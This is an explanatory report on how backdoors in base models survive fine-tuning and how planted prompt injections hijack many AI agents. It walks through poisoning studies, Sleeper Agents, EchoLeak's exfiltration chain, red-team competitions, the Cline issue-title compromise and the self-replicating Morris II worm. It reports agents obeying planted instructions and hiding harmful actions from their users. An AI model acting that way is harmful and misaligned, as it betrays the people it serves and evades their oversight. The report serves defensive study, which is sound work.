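Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more worrying behaviour, including a planted backdoor. In one test, they altered a Qwen model to cheat at computer chess, then trained student models on number lists it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, against 11% for the original model. The students learned from the altered model's token probabilities, which companies that buy ready-made training text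 usually don't have.

A company could therefore give its model a fault by training it on text from a related model, even after checking the text for anything suspicious. None of these experiments tested whether a weakness to a particular jailbreak can spread this way.

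## Can a backdoor in a base model survive in the models built from it?

The weaknesses that fine-tunes inherit from a base model are usually accidents of training, but an attacker can also plant one on purpose. Suppose he gets the marmalade backdoor into a base model, and the furniture shop, the bank and thousands of other companies then fine-tune that model on their own data. He can compromise all of their models with a single word only if the backdoor survives the fine-tuning.

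### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the weights himself.

Developers train base models on text from a vast number of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. They also buy training examples from contractors, who may be careless or dishonest. An attacker can therefore poison this data without access to the model. But he can't be sure that the developer will collect his pages, and he has no control over the rest of the training.

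An attacker needs a copy of the model to alter its weights. He can download an open-weight model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result for others to use. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security company hid a doctored language model on Hugging Face. The attacker can test his backdoor as often as he likes before releasing it, but it will reach only the companies that choose his copy over the original.

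Ordinary tests miss both kinds of attack. A developer usually tests a model by scoring its answers to thousands of questions. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the model gets a normal score. Guessing the trigger is hopeless without some clue, because even a four-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of about 10^18 sequences.

In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described BadNets, image classifiers that gave a wrong answer whenever a small visual pattern appeared. Their backdoored classifier for American road signs misread a stop sign with a particular sticker, and some of the effect remained after they retrained the classifier on Swedish signs. In 2020 Keita Kurita and colleagues altered the weights of pre-trained language models so that certain rare words would change how the models classified a text, even after someone else had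 fine-tuned them for that task.

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in chat models and then tried to remove them with safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that such backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to the abstract of *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

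Hubinger's team planted these backdoors themselves, with full control of the training. An outsider who can only publish web pages has a harder task.

### 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker doesn't have to poison a fixed share of a model's training data, at least for one simple backdoor. Researchers had assumed that a fixed share, such as 0.1%, was necessary. That would have meant that larger models took more documents to poison, because they train on more data.

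In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other half, all smaller models, used half or twice that ratio. At the standard ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

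The team measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a text has n tokens, and p_i is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

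The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in other tests. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned during fine-tuning to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

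A model that writes gibberish after a strange phrase would do little harm, though the backdoor could make an agent useless on any web page that contained the phrase. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor larger models, or to produce more harmful behaviour such as ignoring safety training.

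An attacker can easily write 250 documents but may struggle to get them into a developer's training data. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, and notes that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set, which is far more than 250 documents.

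### From poisoned web pages to a working agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive in a finished agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The training stages were, in order, imitation of good examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

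The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server. By replacing that program, the attacker could change the attack at any time without touching the model again. The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and the other was an ordinary kind of file path that would appear on one targeted organisation's computers without the attacker's help. The table shows the share of about 1,000 test requests on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

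| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts corresponds to an average chance of at least about 8% per attempt. Even 8% is a serious risk for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On terminal tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

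The result depended on the style of the poisoned documents. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, as a changelog or forum answer might. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not target false claims the model has learned. Documents that state the rule as a fact are also harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical prose.

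Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but that study did not test this. Their own main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. They also tried smaller amounts, but only with the rare string and in single runs. The largest agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% with about 50,000, a difference that is probably noise. No one has yet shown that a few hundred web pages can plant a dangerous backdoor that reaches a finished agent.

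Later training can also suppress a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in each of four Llama and Qwen models at the stage where a model learns from example replies. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples made the models answer more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, by either of two standard methods, then reduced that rate to close to zero on all four models.

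The preference data help reconcile the two results. Both teams used a public Anthropic dataset in which the less harmful replies are preferred. Training on it works directly against a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but the dataset contains little that would discourage a model from running a particular terminal command. In Hu's experiments, preference training left the backdoor almost unchanged.

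Sanderson and colleagues also found that the suppressed backdoor was easy to reactivate. On the smallest Qwen model, an attacker who had poisoned 0.5% of the refusals could make the trigger work nearly every time by tampering with no more than 1% of the preference data. Without the poisoned refusals, the attacker had to tamper with 2%. With the other method of preference training, neither attack had much effect alone, but combining them worked.

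### Fine-tuning on an unrelated task

A backdoor that gets through the developer's training must then survive fine-tuning by the furniture shop and the bank. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MetaBackdoor* with a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by any words in it.

Developers give a language model the position of each token so that it can use word order, and the model can also learn from these positions to behave differently when a text is long. To test whether a backdoor relied on them, Wen and colleagues gave a backdoored model short texts but altered the position numbers so that the tokens appeared further apart. With normal positions, the model gave the attacker's answer for 24% of the texts, about as often as that answer was correct. Doubling the distances raised this to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

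In one version, the backdoor makes the model reveal its system prompt once the input is long enough. The model revealed even prompts that it hadn't seen in training, including strings of random characters. A single backdoor of this kind could therefore expose a different secret at every company that deploys the shared model.

The researchers planted this version using coding examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a company checking its accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. But this was only one fine-tuning task, and it weakened the backdoor by more than half.

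Attackers who control the weights can make a backdoor more likely to survive by choosing where in the model to put it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inject Once Survive Later* with robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The trigger was an everyday object in the robot's view. After planting the backdoor with their method, INFUSE, they fine-tuned the models on clean examples, as a customer would, and compared the result with that of an earlier method, BadVLA.

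| Model and setting | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| π0.5, simulation | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The percentages are not shares of attempts. Let T be the share of tasks that the backdoored robot completes with the trigger in view, and C the share without it. Let T₀ and C₀ be the same shares for a robot with a clean model. The attack success rate is then

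(1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀), up to a maximum of 100%

A high score means the trigger stops the robot from doing its job and the robot otherwise works normally. It doesn't mean the robot made the movement the attacker wanted. Even with a clean model, the real robot arm completed only about 29% of its tasks. With the backdoored model, it completed 28% when the trigger object was absent and 5% when it was present.

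### Why some weights barely change

Fine-tuning changes a weight only as far as the new examples push on it. Consider one layer of a model, which multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. A training step on that input changes the table by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ

where η is the size of the step and g records how the model's error depends on each of the layer's outputs. Now suppose that the trigger adds a feature u to the input. The layer's response to that feature changes by

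ΔW u = −η g (x·u)

If the company's clean examples contain nothing like u, then x·u is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the response to the trigger. But in a real model the trigger usually overlaps with ordinary features, and changes in other layers can weaken its effect. So a backdoor may fade during fine-tuning even though no example was meant to remove it.

Fine-tuning also changes some parts of a model less than others. The vision layers of a robot model can already recognise a cup, so new examples change them little, but the part that turns the model's plan into movements has to adapt to each new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and found that the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's own position.

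The researchers therefore planted the backdoor only in the stable parts of the model and kept the rest fixed. After clean fine-tuning, this version scored 95.3%, compared with 42.2% for a backdoor spread across the whole model and 10.8% for one placed in the parts that change most.

Chat models have no separate part for controlling motors, so the difference between their stable and unstable parts may be smaller. But many companies fine-tune chat models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Any backdoor in those weights remains, although the weights LoRA adds may counteract it.

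### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

A company might test a base model for backdoors before building on it. An attacker can prepare for this by making a backdoor that does nothing until the company fine-tunes the model.

Earlier attempts relied either on the customer leaving part of the model alone or on the customer's task being similar to the model's original one. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, note that the success rate of one attack from 2019 fell from 99% to zero when the customer retrained every layer. Their own method, published in November 2026, works on image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. It has three stages:

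1. Fine-tune several copies of the encoder, as the customer might, and search for a faint pattern that works as a trigger on those copies but not on the original.
2. Train the encoder to do the customer's expected task and, at the same time, to give the attacker's answer when the pattern is present.
3. Train the encoder to stop responding to the pattern, while changing it as little as possible, and release it.

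In one test, the customer wanted to classify satellite images. The trigger worked on 99.5% of images after the second stage and on 0.01% after the third. After the customer fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean images, it worked on 87%. Testing for the trigger before fine-tuning would have found nothing, partly because the released encoder classified satellite images no better than chance.

Doing the customer's task in the second stage seems important, because the better the encoder had learned that task, the more of the backdoor came back. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the task, so fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite them.

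This also limits the attack, because the attacker has to know roughly what the customer will do with the model. When the attacker prepared with one collection of satellite images and the customer used another, the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen answer on 87% of eligible images with one type of encoder and 49% with another. When the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers and the customer used handwritten digits, it did so on 0.04% of them. A dormant backdoor of this kind would suit an attack on many hospitals that all examine the same kind of scan, but it would be much less useful against 10,000 companies with different tasks.

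In 2025, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues described a backdoor for language models that also stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. Their method usually lost most of its effect in Jin's tests on images, but those tests don't show how well it works on text.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Patronus, a defence that Zhao and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to find the words that trigger the backdoor, which stay the same even when fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the backdoors that Patronus targets, the trigger is recognisable because all texts containing it have almost the same internal representation. In one backdoored model, the average similarity between the representations of two different texts was 0.69 without the trigger and 0.99 with it, where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction.

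The program starts with random words, inserts them into ordinary texts and uses the model's gradient to choose replacements that bring the representations closer together, much as GCG chooses tokens. It flagged 435 of 436 backdoored models. That figure does not cover false alarms, which would matter to a company checking mostly clean models. Finding every trigger was harder. The slowest and most thorough search found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. Searching 30 models this way took 12 to 32 hours, or roughly 25 minutes to an hour each.

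Once the program has found some triggers, a company can add them to its own training examples, keep the correct answers and fine-tune the model again. On a film-review task, this cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 7.7%, slightly below the 8.0% for a clean model, without reducing accuracy. With six other defences, the success rate stayed between 25% and 99%. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so every company that had downloaded a poisoned one would have to make a repair like this itself.

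The main tests used BERT and similar models, which are much smaller than today's chat models and mostly classify text. Patronus also looks for trigger words, and some backdoors don't have any. Wen and colleagues tried three other defences against their length trigger:

- One deletes words that look out of place. At its strictest setting, the attack still worked on 90.5% of inputs, and it failed on the others only because the deletions had made them too short.
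- Another looks for outputs that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. It found nothing useful.
- The third mixes other text into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays oddly constant. It worked only when the added text made the input long enough to set off the backdoor.

Wen and colleagues point out that a defender who suspected a length trigger could easily find it by giving the model similar texts of different lengths. The standard methods failed because their designers assumed a different kind of trigger.

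Dormant backdoors also proved hard to remove. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Removing little-used parts of the fine-tuned satellite model cut the attack's success rate to 20%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success rate to 48%. Another defence pushed the rate below 4%, but it rose to as high as 47% after more fine-tuning. One filter looked effective mainly because it rejected at least 79% of harmless images. A tool called CLIP-Inspector did much better, detecting all five backdoored models it examined and reducing the attack's success rate to about 2%, with an accuracy of 95%. However, it works only on CLIP, one family of image models.

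For agents, the best defence may not require finding the trigger. Hu and colleagues note that their backdoor can't do any damage until the agent runs a command, whatever caused it to do so. A company can run its agent in an isolated environment, restrict the commands it may use, or require a person to approve risky ones.

### Surviving in some fine-tunes or in all of them

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None of the studies reports finding a backdoor in a widely used base model. That isn't strong evidence that such models have no backdoors, since existing tests can miss them even when researchers know they are there.

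The experiments also don't show what share of the models built from a base model would inherit its backdoor. Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT in two ways and fine-tuned the backdoored models on nine tasks. The table shows the attack success rate on test texts, without any defence. A clean model's rate is above zero because it also makes mistakes.

| Task | Clean BERT | Backdoor planted with NeuBA | Backdoor planted with POR |
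|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language (OLID) | 30.9% | 87.9% | 100% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 8.0% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 25.3% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Spam (Ling) | 4.1% | 40.9% | 98.5% |
| News topics (AG News) | 5.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.4% | 31.5% | 58.6% |
| Twitter posts | 7.4% | 26.9% | 98.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 12.1% | 23.8% | 80.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.5% |

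Hardly any of these models had results close to NeuBA's average of 45%. The backdoor stayed strong in three of them and almost disappeared from the one trained on IMDB reviews. Subject matter can't be the only reason for the difference, since the SST-2 model also classified film reviews. An attacker who had tested the backdoor only on SST-2 would have greatly overestimated how widely it would work.

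The POR backdoor worked on more than half of the texts in all nine models. With so few models tested, the true share of models in which it works that well could still be as low as about 66%. That figure assumes the nine are a random sample of the models companies build, which they are not, because one team trained all of them in much the same way. Companies use different data, train for different lengths of time and sometimes repeat the safety training.

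MetaBackdoor's 40% is the success rate on one fine-tuned model, not the share of models that inherited the backdoor. If every company's fine-tune behaved like that one, an attacker who could keep trying would eventually succeed against nearly all 10,000. But he might succeed against very few if other fine-tuning tasks removed the backdoor completely.

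## How can one planted message hijack many people's agents?

An attacker who can't plant a backdoor in a model can still write something for it to read. The furniture shop's agent reads customers' emails, the bank's agent reads documents that loan applicants upload, and both may search the web. If both agents read a web page that contains the attacker's prompt injection, both may act for the attacker, even though the attacker has never logged in to either company's systems.

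### How a message gets in front of many agents

As with the recruiter's CVs, the model reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's text together. Most systems label each part, and developers train their models to give the owner's part priority. But *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. The labels are part of that sequence, so the model usually follows them but nothing forces it to.

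A model can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction in an email. If a user asks her agent to deal with her inbox, for example, it should probably act on a colleague's request to move a meeting. The model has to judge which requests its user would want it to carry out, and an attacker can disguise a malicious request as one of them.

Attackers can email their targets directly, and each copy stays in an inbox until an agent reads it. An attacker can instead put a single copy on a web page, but agents then have to find it. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two real campaigns, discovered by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search results so that agents would find pages with hidden instructions to make cryptocurrency payments. An attacker can also add a review or comment to a page that agents already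 visit, or edit a document that several companies share.

### Four steps that must all succeed

A planted message hijacks an agent only if four conditions are met: the agent retrieves the message, the agent obeys it, the agent has the permissions the attack needs, and no filter or person blocks the resulting action. Suppose the attacker emails all 10,000 companies a message telling their agents to send him customer records. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the agents that met every earlier condition.

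| Step | Share that get through | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the message | 60% | 6,000 |
| The agent obeys it | 50% | 3,000 |
| The agent can read customer records and send them out | 20% | 600 |
| No filter or person stops it | 50% | 300 |

The attacker hijacks 3% of the fleet. The shared model mainly affects the second step. Even if the model obeyed the message every time, the attacker would hijack only 600 agents, or 6%.

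Sending more messages helps an attacker with some steps but not others. If ten differently worded emails each had an independent 50% chance of working, 99.9% of the agents that read them all would obey at least one. But more emails won't help if the owner never connected the agent to customer records. Willison (2025) lists three things an attacker needs for this kind of theft: an agent with access to private data, a way to put the attacker's text in front of it, and a way to get the data out. A researcher at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, says a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is low-risk.

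The steps may also be related, because the companies that give their agents broad permissions may be the ones that don't check what the agents do. If 90% of the 600 agents in the last step had no effective check, the attacker would hijack 540 of them, even if most of the other companies checked everything.

### Planted instructions on the real web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text meant to give orders to AI systems (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They found it on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Including pages from two other search services, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions.

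Most of the instructions were copies of one another, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One template, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Website owners had planted about 81% of the instructions found in the main search, often to confuse or identify the bots that read their sites. Roughly 70% of all the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments.

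The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing one of these instructions, and gave every model each page in four formats. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small open-weight models obeyed 4.2% of the time and closed models 0.6%.

The page format mattered as much as the model. When software had stripped the page down to plain text, the models obeyed 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code. The code often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, which may make a model suspicious. So if the furniture shop's agent reads plain text and the bank's reads HTML, the same page may hijack only the shop's agent, though both run on the same model. (Some of HTML's advantage is false, because many pages were too long for the smaller models, which failed without producing a summary.)

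These rates come from crude instructions not tuned to the models, and a summary can't do much damage. Google also searched the public web and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, and requests that bots stay away. It saw few attempts at data theft, all unsophisticated. But the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of a page designed to get past an AI system that reviews adverts.

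### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a much more capable attack on a product that thousands of companies used. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how one email could make it leak company data:

1. The attacker writes an email that looks like an ordinary request to the employee, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter lets it through.
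2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and follows the attacker's instructions.
3. Copilot puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its reply. A second filter should remove outside links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data out. The browser would normally block an unapproved website, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

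EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. An earlier Copilot flaw, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, required the user to click a link.

The first two steps exploited the way a model reads text, and the last two exploited ordinary product code. Fixing either the link filter or the list of approved sites would have stopped the attack from working without a click. A company running the same model in a different product would not have had those two flaws.

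Windows Central reports that Copilot's default configuration left its users exposed. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, so the number of real deployments was at least as large as in the hypothetical example here. It is unknown how many of these businesses a single email campaign could have compromised.

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw for everyone at once, and did so in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security found the attack. SecurityWeek reports that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

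Microsoft knew of no attack on any customer. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the exploit but listed no exploitation, according to the public record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a live product.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with invisible instructions made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed this flaw centrally too, in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

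### Two red-teaming competitions

EchoLeak shows that one message could work on one product. To find out how often a message works across different models and tasks, researchers need many attacks on many agents. The security company Gray Swan has collected such attacks by running public competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants win prizes for hijacking simulated agents.

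*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers its successor.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
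| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the first competition, a participant could talk to the agent directly or plant text in something it read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. These rates are higher than the rate per attempt, presumably because a session could include several attempts. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario that participants tried on it.

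One template from that competition, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also worked in 33% of scenarios on two models from other companies, Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. In a talk on the results, Zou said 15% to 50% of attacks transferred to other models.

The second competition tested only planted text. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. For example, an attacker might use a marketing email to make an agent mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

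Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Of the attacks that had broken a large Qwen model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who wants one message to work on agents that run on different models should therefore develop it on the hardest model he can break. These figures may exaggerate how naturally attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model for another.

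Many of the attacks failed when the researchers repeated them, even on the original model. They worked again on Claude and GPT models at least half the time. A message that reached 1,000 identical agents in the middle of identical tasks might therefore hijack only about 500.

The most versatile template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, but this doesn't show that one fixed message would work that widely. The researchers identified the template by grouping 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, which could cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of those models and scenarios. They grouped only successes, so the result doesn't show how often the template failed. The attacker could also change a few words to suit each scenario, whereas a message planted on a single web page has the same wording for every agent that reads it, whether the agent handles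 refunds or mortgage applications.

Unlike a real attacker, participants could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

The totals also count many nearly identical attacks, because the 2026 report removed only exact duplicates. Lambda, in *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, describes another competition in which a substantial group of the 1,433 winning attacks shared the same rhetorical patterns across unrelated tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may mostly repeat one attack, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

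Newer agents may be harder to break. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hijack one assistant all failed. If those attempts were independent and typical, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. An attacker who tried once on each of 10,000 such agents would then expect to hijack fewer than five. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed. Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has since announced a contest on the agent software that companies use.

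### Real attacks and demonstrations in 2026

There seems to be no confirmed case of one planted message hijacking agents that belong to many owners. The closest real attack hijacked only one agent and then harmed many people.

The developers of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used an agent to sort the problem reports that users posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent ran on Claude and read the title of every new report. Anyone could post a report, and the agent had permission to run commands, so an attacker could put a command in the title (Willison, 2026). The security researcher Adnan Khan published this flaw on 9 February 2026, after getting no response from Cline.

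Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing key to release a tampered version of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the theft to a prompt injection in the title of one report. The tampered version secretly installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The release stayed online for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though some people may have downloaded it more than once.

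The tampered program reached developers as an ordinary software update. Their own agents never read the attacker's message, and the update would have reached them whatever model they used. Claude did follow the instructions in the planted title, but Cline had let strangers send text to an agent with far more power than it needed to sort reports.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a single post could reach agents belonging to many owners. Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, which can have access to a user's files and passwords. In February 2026, Fortune reported that researchers at the security company Wiz could edit live posts on the site, so an attacker could have put instructions in front of potentially millions of agents. The flaw was in the website, not in any model, and Wiz showed only that it could change the posts.

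Other people did attack agents on Moltbook. *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by Zenity Labs, describes posts that seemed designed to manipulate other agents. *Lessons from Moltbook*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that one actor was behind most of the prompt injections researchers saw there. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified harmful content in more than 228,000 posts from a 17-day period. Counts of malicious posts measure attempts, so they can't show how many agents obeyed.

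Some of the year's other demonstrations hardly depended on the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's email and calendar. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but never checks that the click is real. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. The flaw was in the extension's code, so an attacker didn't need text that would fool the model.

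In October, Zenity Labs showed that one prompt injection could compromise every agent in an Amazon cloud account. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) explains that the researchers tricked one public agent into revealing its temporary access keys. By default, those keys also let them read, change or delete every other agent the account ran on Amazon's AgentCore platform in the same region. Unit 42 had found a similar problem in the platform's starter toolkit, which gave new agents permissions across the whole account.

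The attack as described stayed within one account, so it would not have spread from the furniture shop to the bank. Inside that account, running a different model for each agent would have made no difference, because the attack did not require the other agents to read the attacker's message.

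## Can an exploit spread from agent to agent?

An attacker who plants a message normally has to wait for each agent to come across it. The message can spread further if the agents that obey it also pass it on. Suppose an attacker emails the furniture shop with instructions for its agent to copy the whole email into its next message to the bank. If the bank's agent also obeys, the attacker has reached a company he never wrote to, through a sender the bank trusts.

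Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, call such a text a self-replicating prompt. It has three parts: a jailbreak that gets the model to follow the rest, an instruction to copy the text into the model's output, and a harmful task. The name "worm" comes from programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, but a self-replicating prompt doesn't have to break into anything. (The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) does break into machines, using a language model to plan each attack.)

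The prompt's spread depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent infects. If the average is two, a single hijacked agent leads to about 1,000 new infections at the tenth step. The prompt eventually dies out if the average is below one.

### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targets email assistants that look up related old emails before drafting a new one:

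1. The attacker emails someone whose assistant stores the message with all the others.
2. The user later asks for a draft, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background.
3. The model copies the prompt into the draft, along with private details from other emails.
4. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

The researchers tested this on 20 mailboxes, each holding 100 real emails from Enron employees. The assistant ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it retrieved 20 emails for each draft, it retrieved the prompt, copied it and leaked data about 20% of the time, both when writing replies and when expanding drafts. At that rate, an infected mailbox would have to send more than five emails containing the prompt to uninfected people for the worm to grow.

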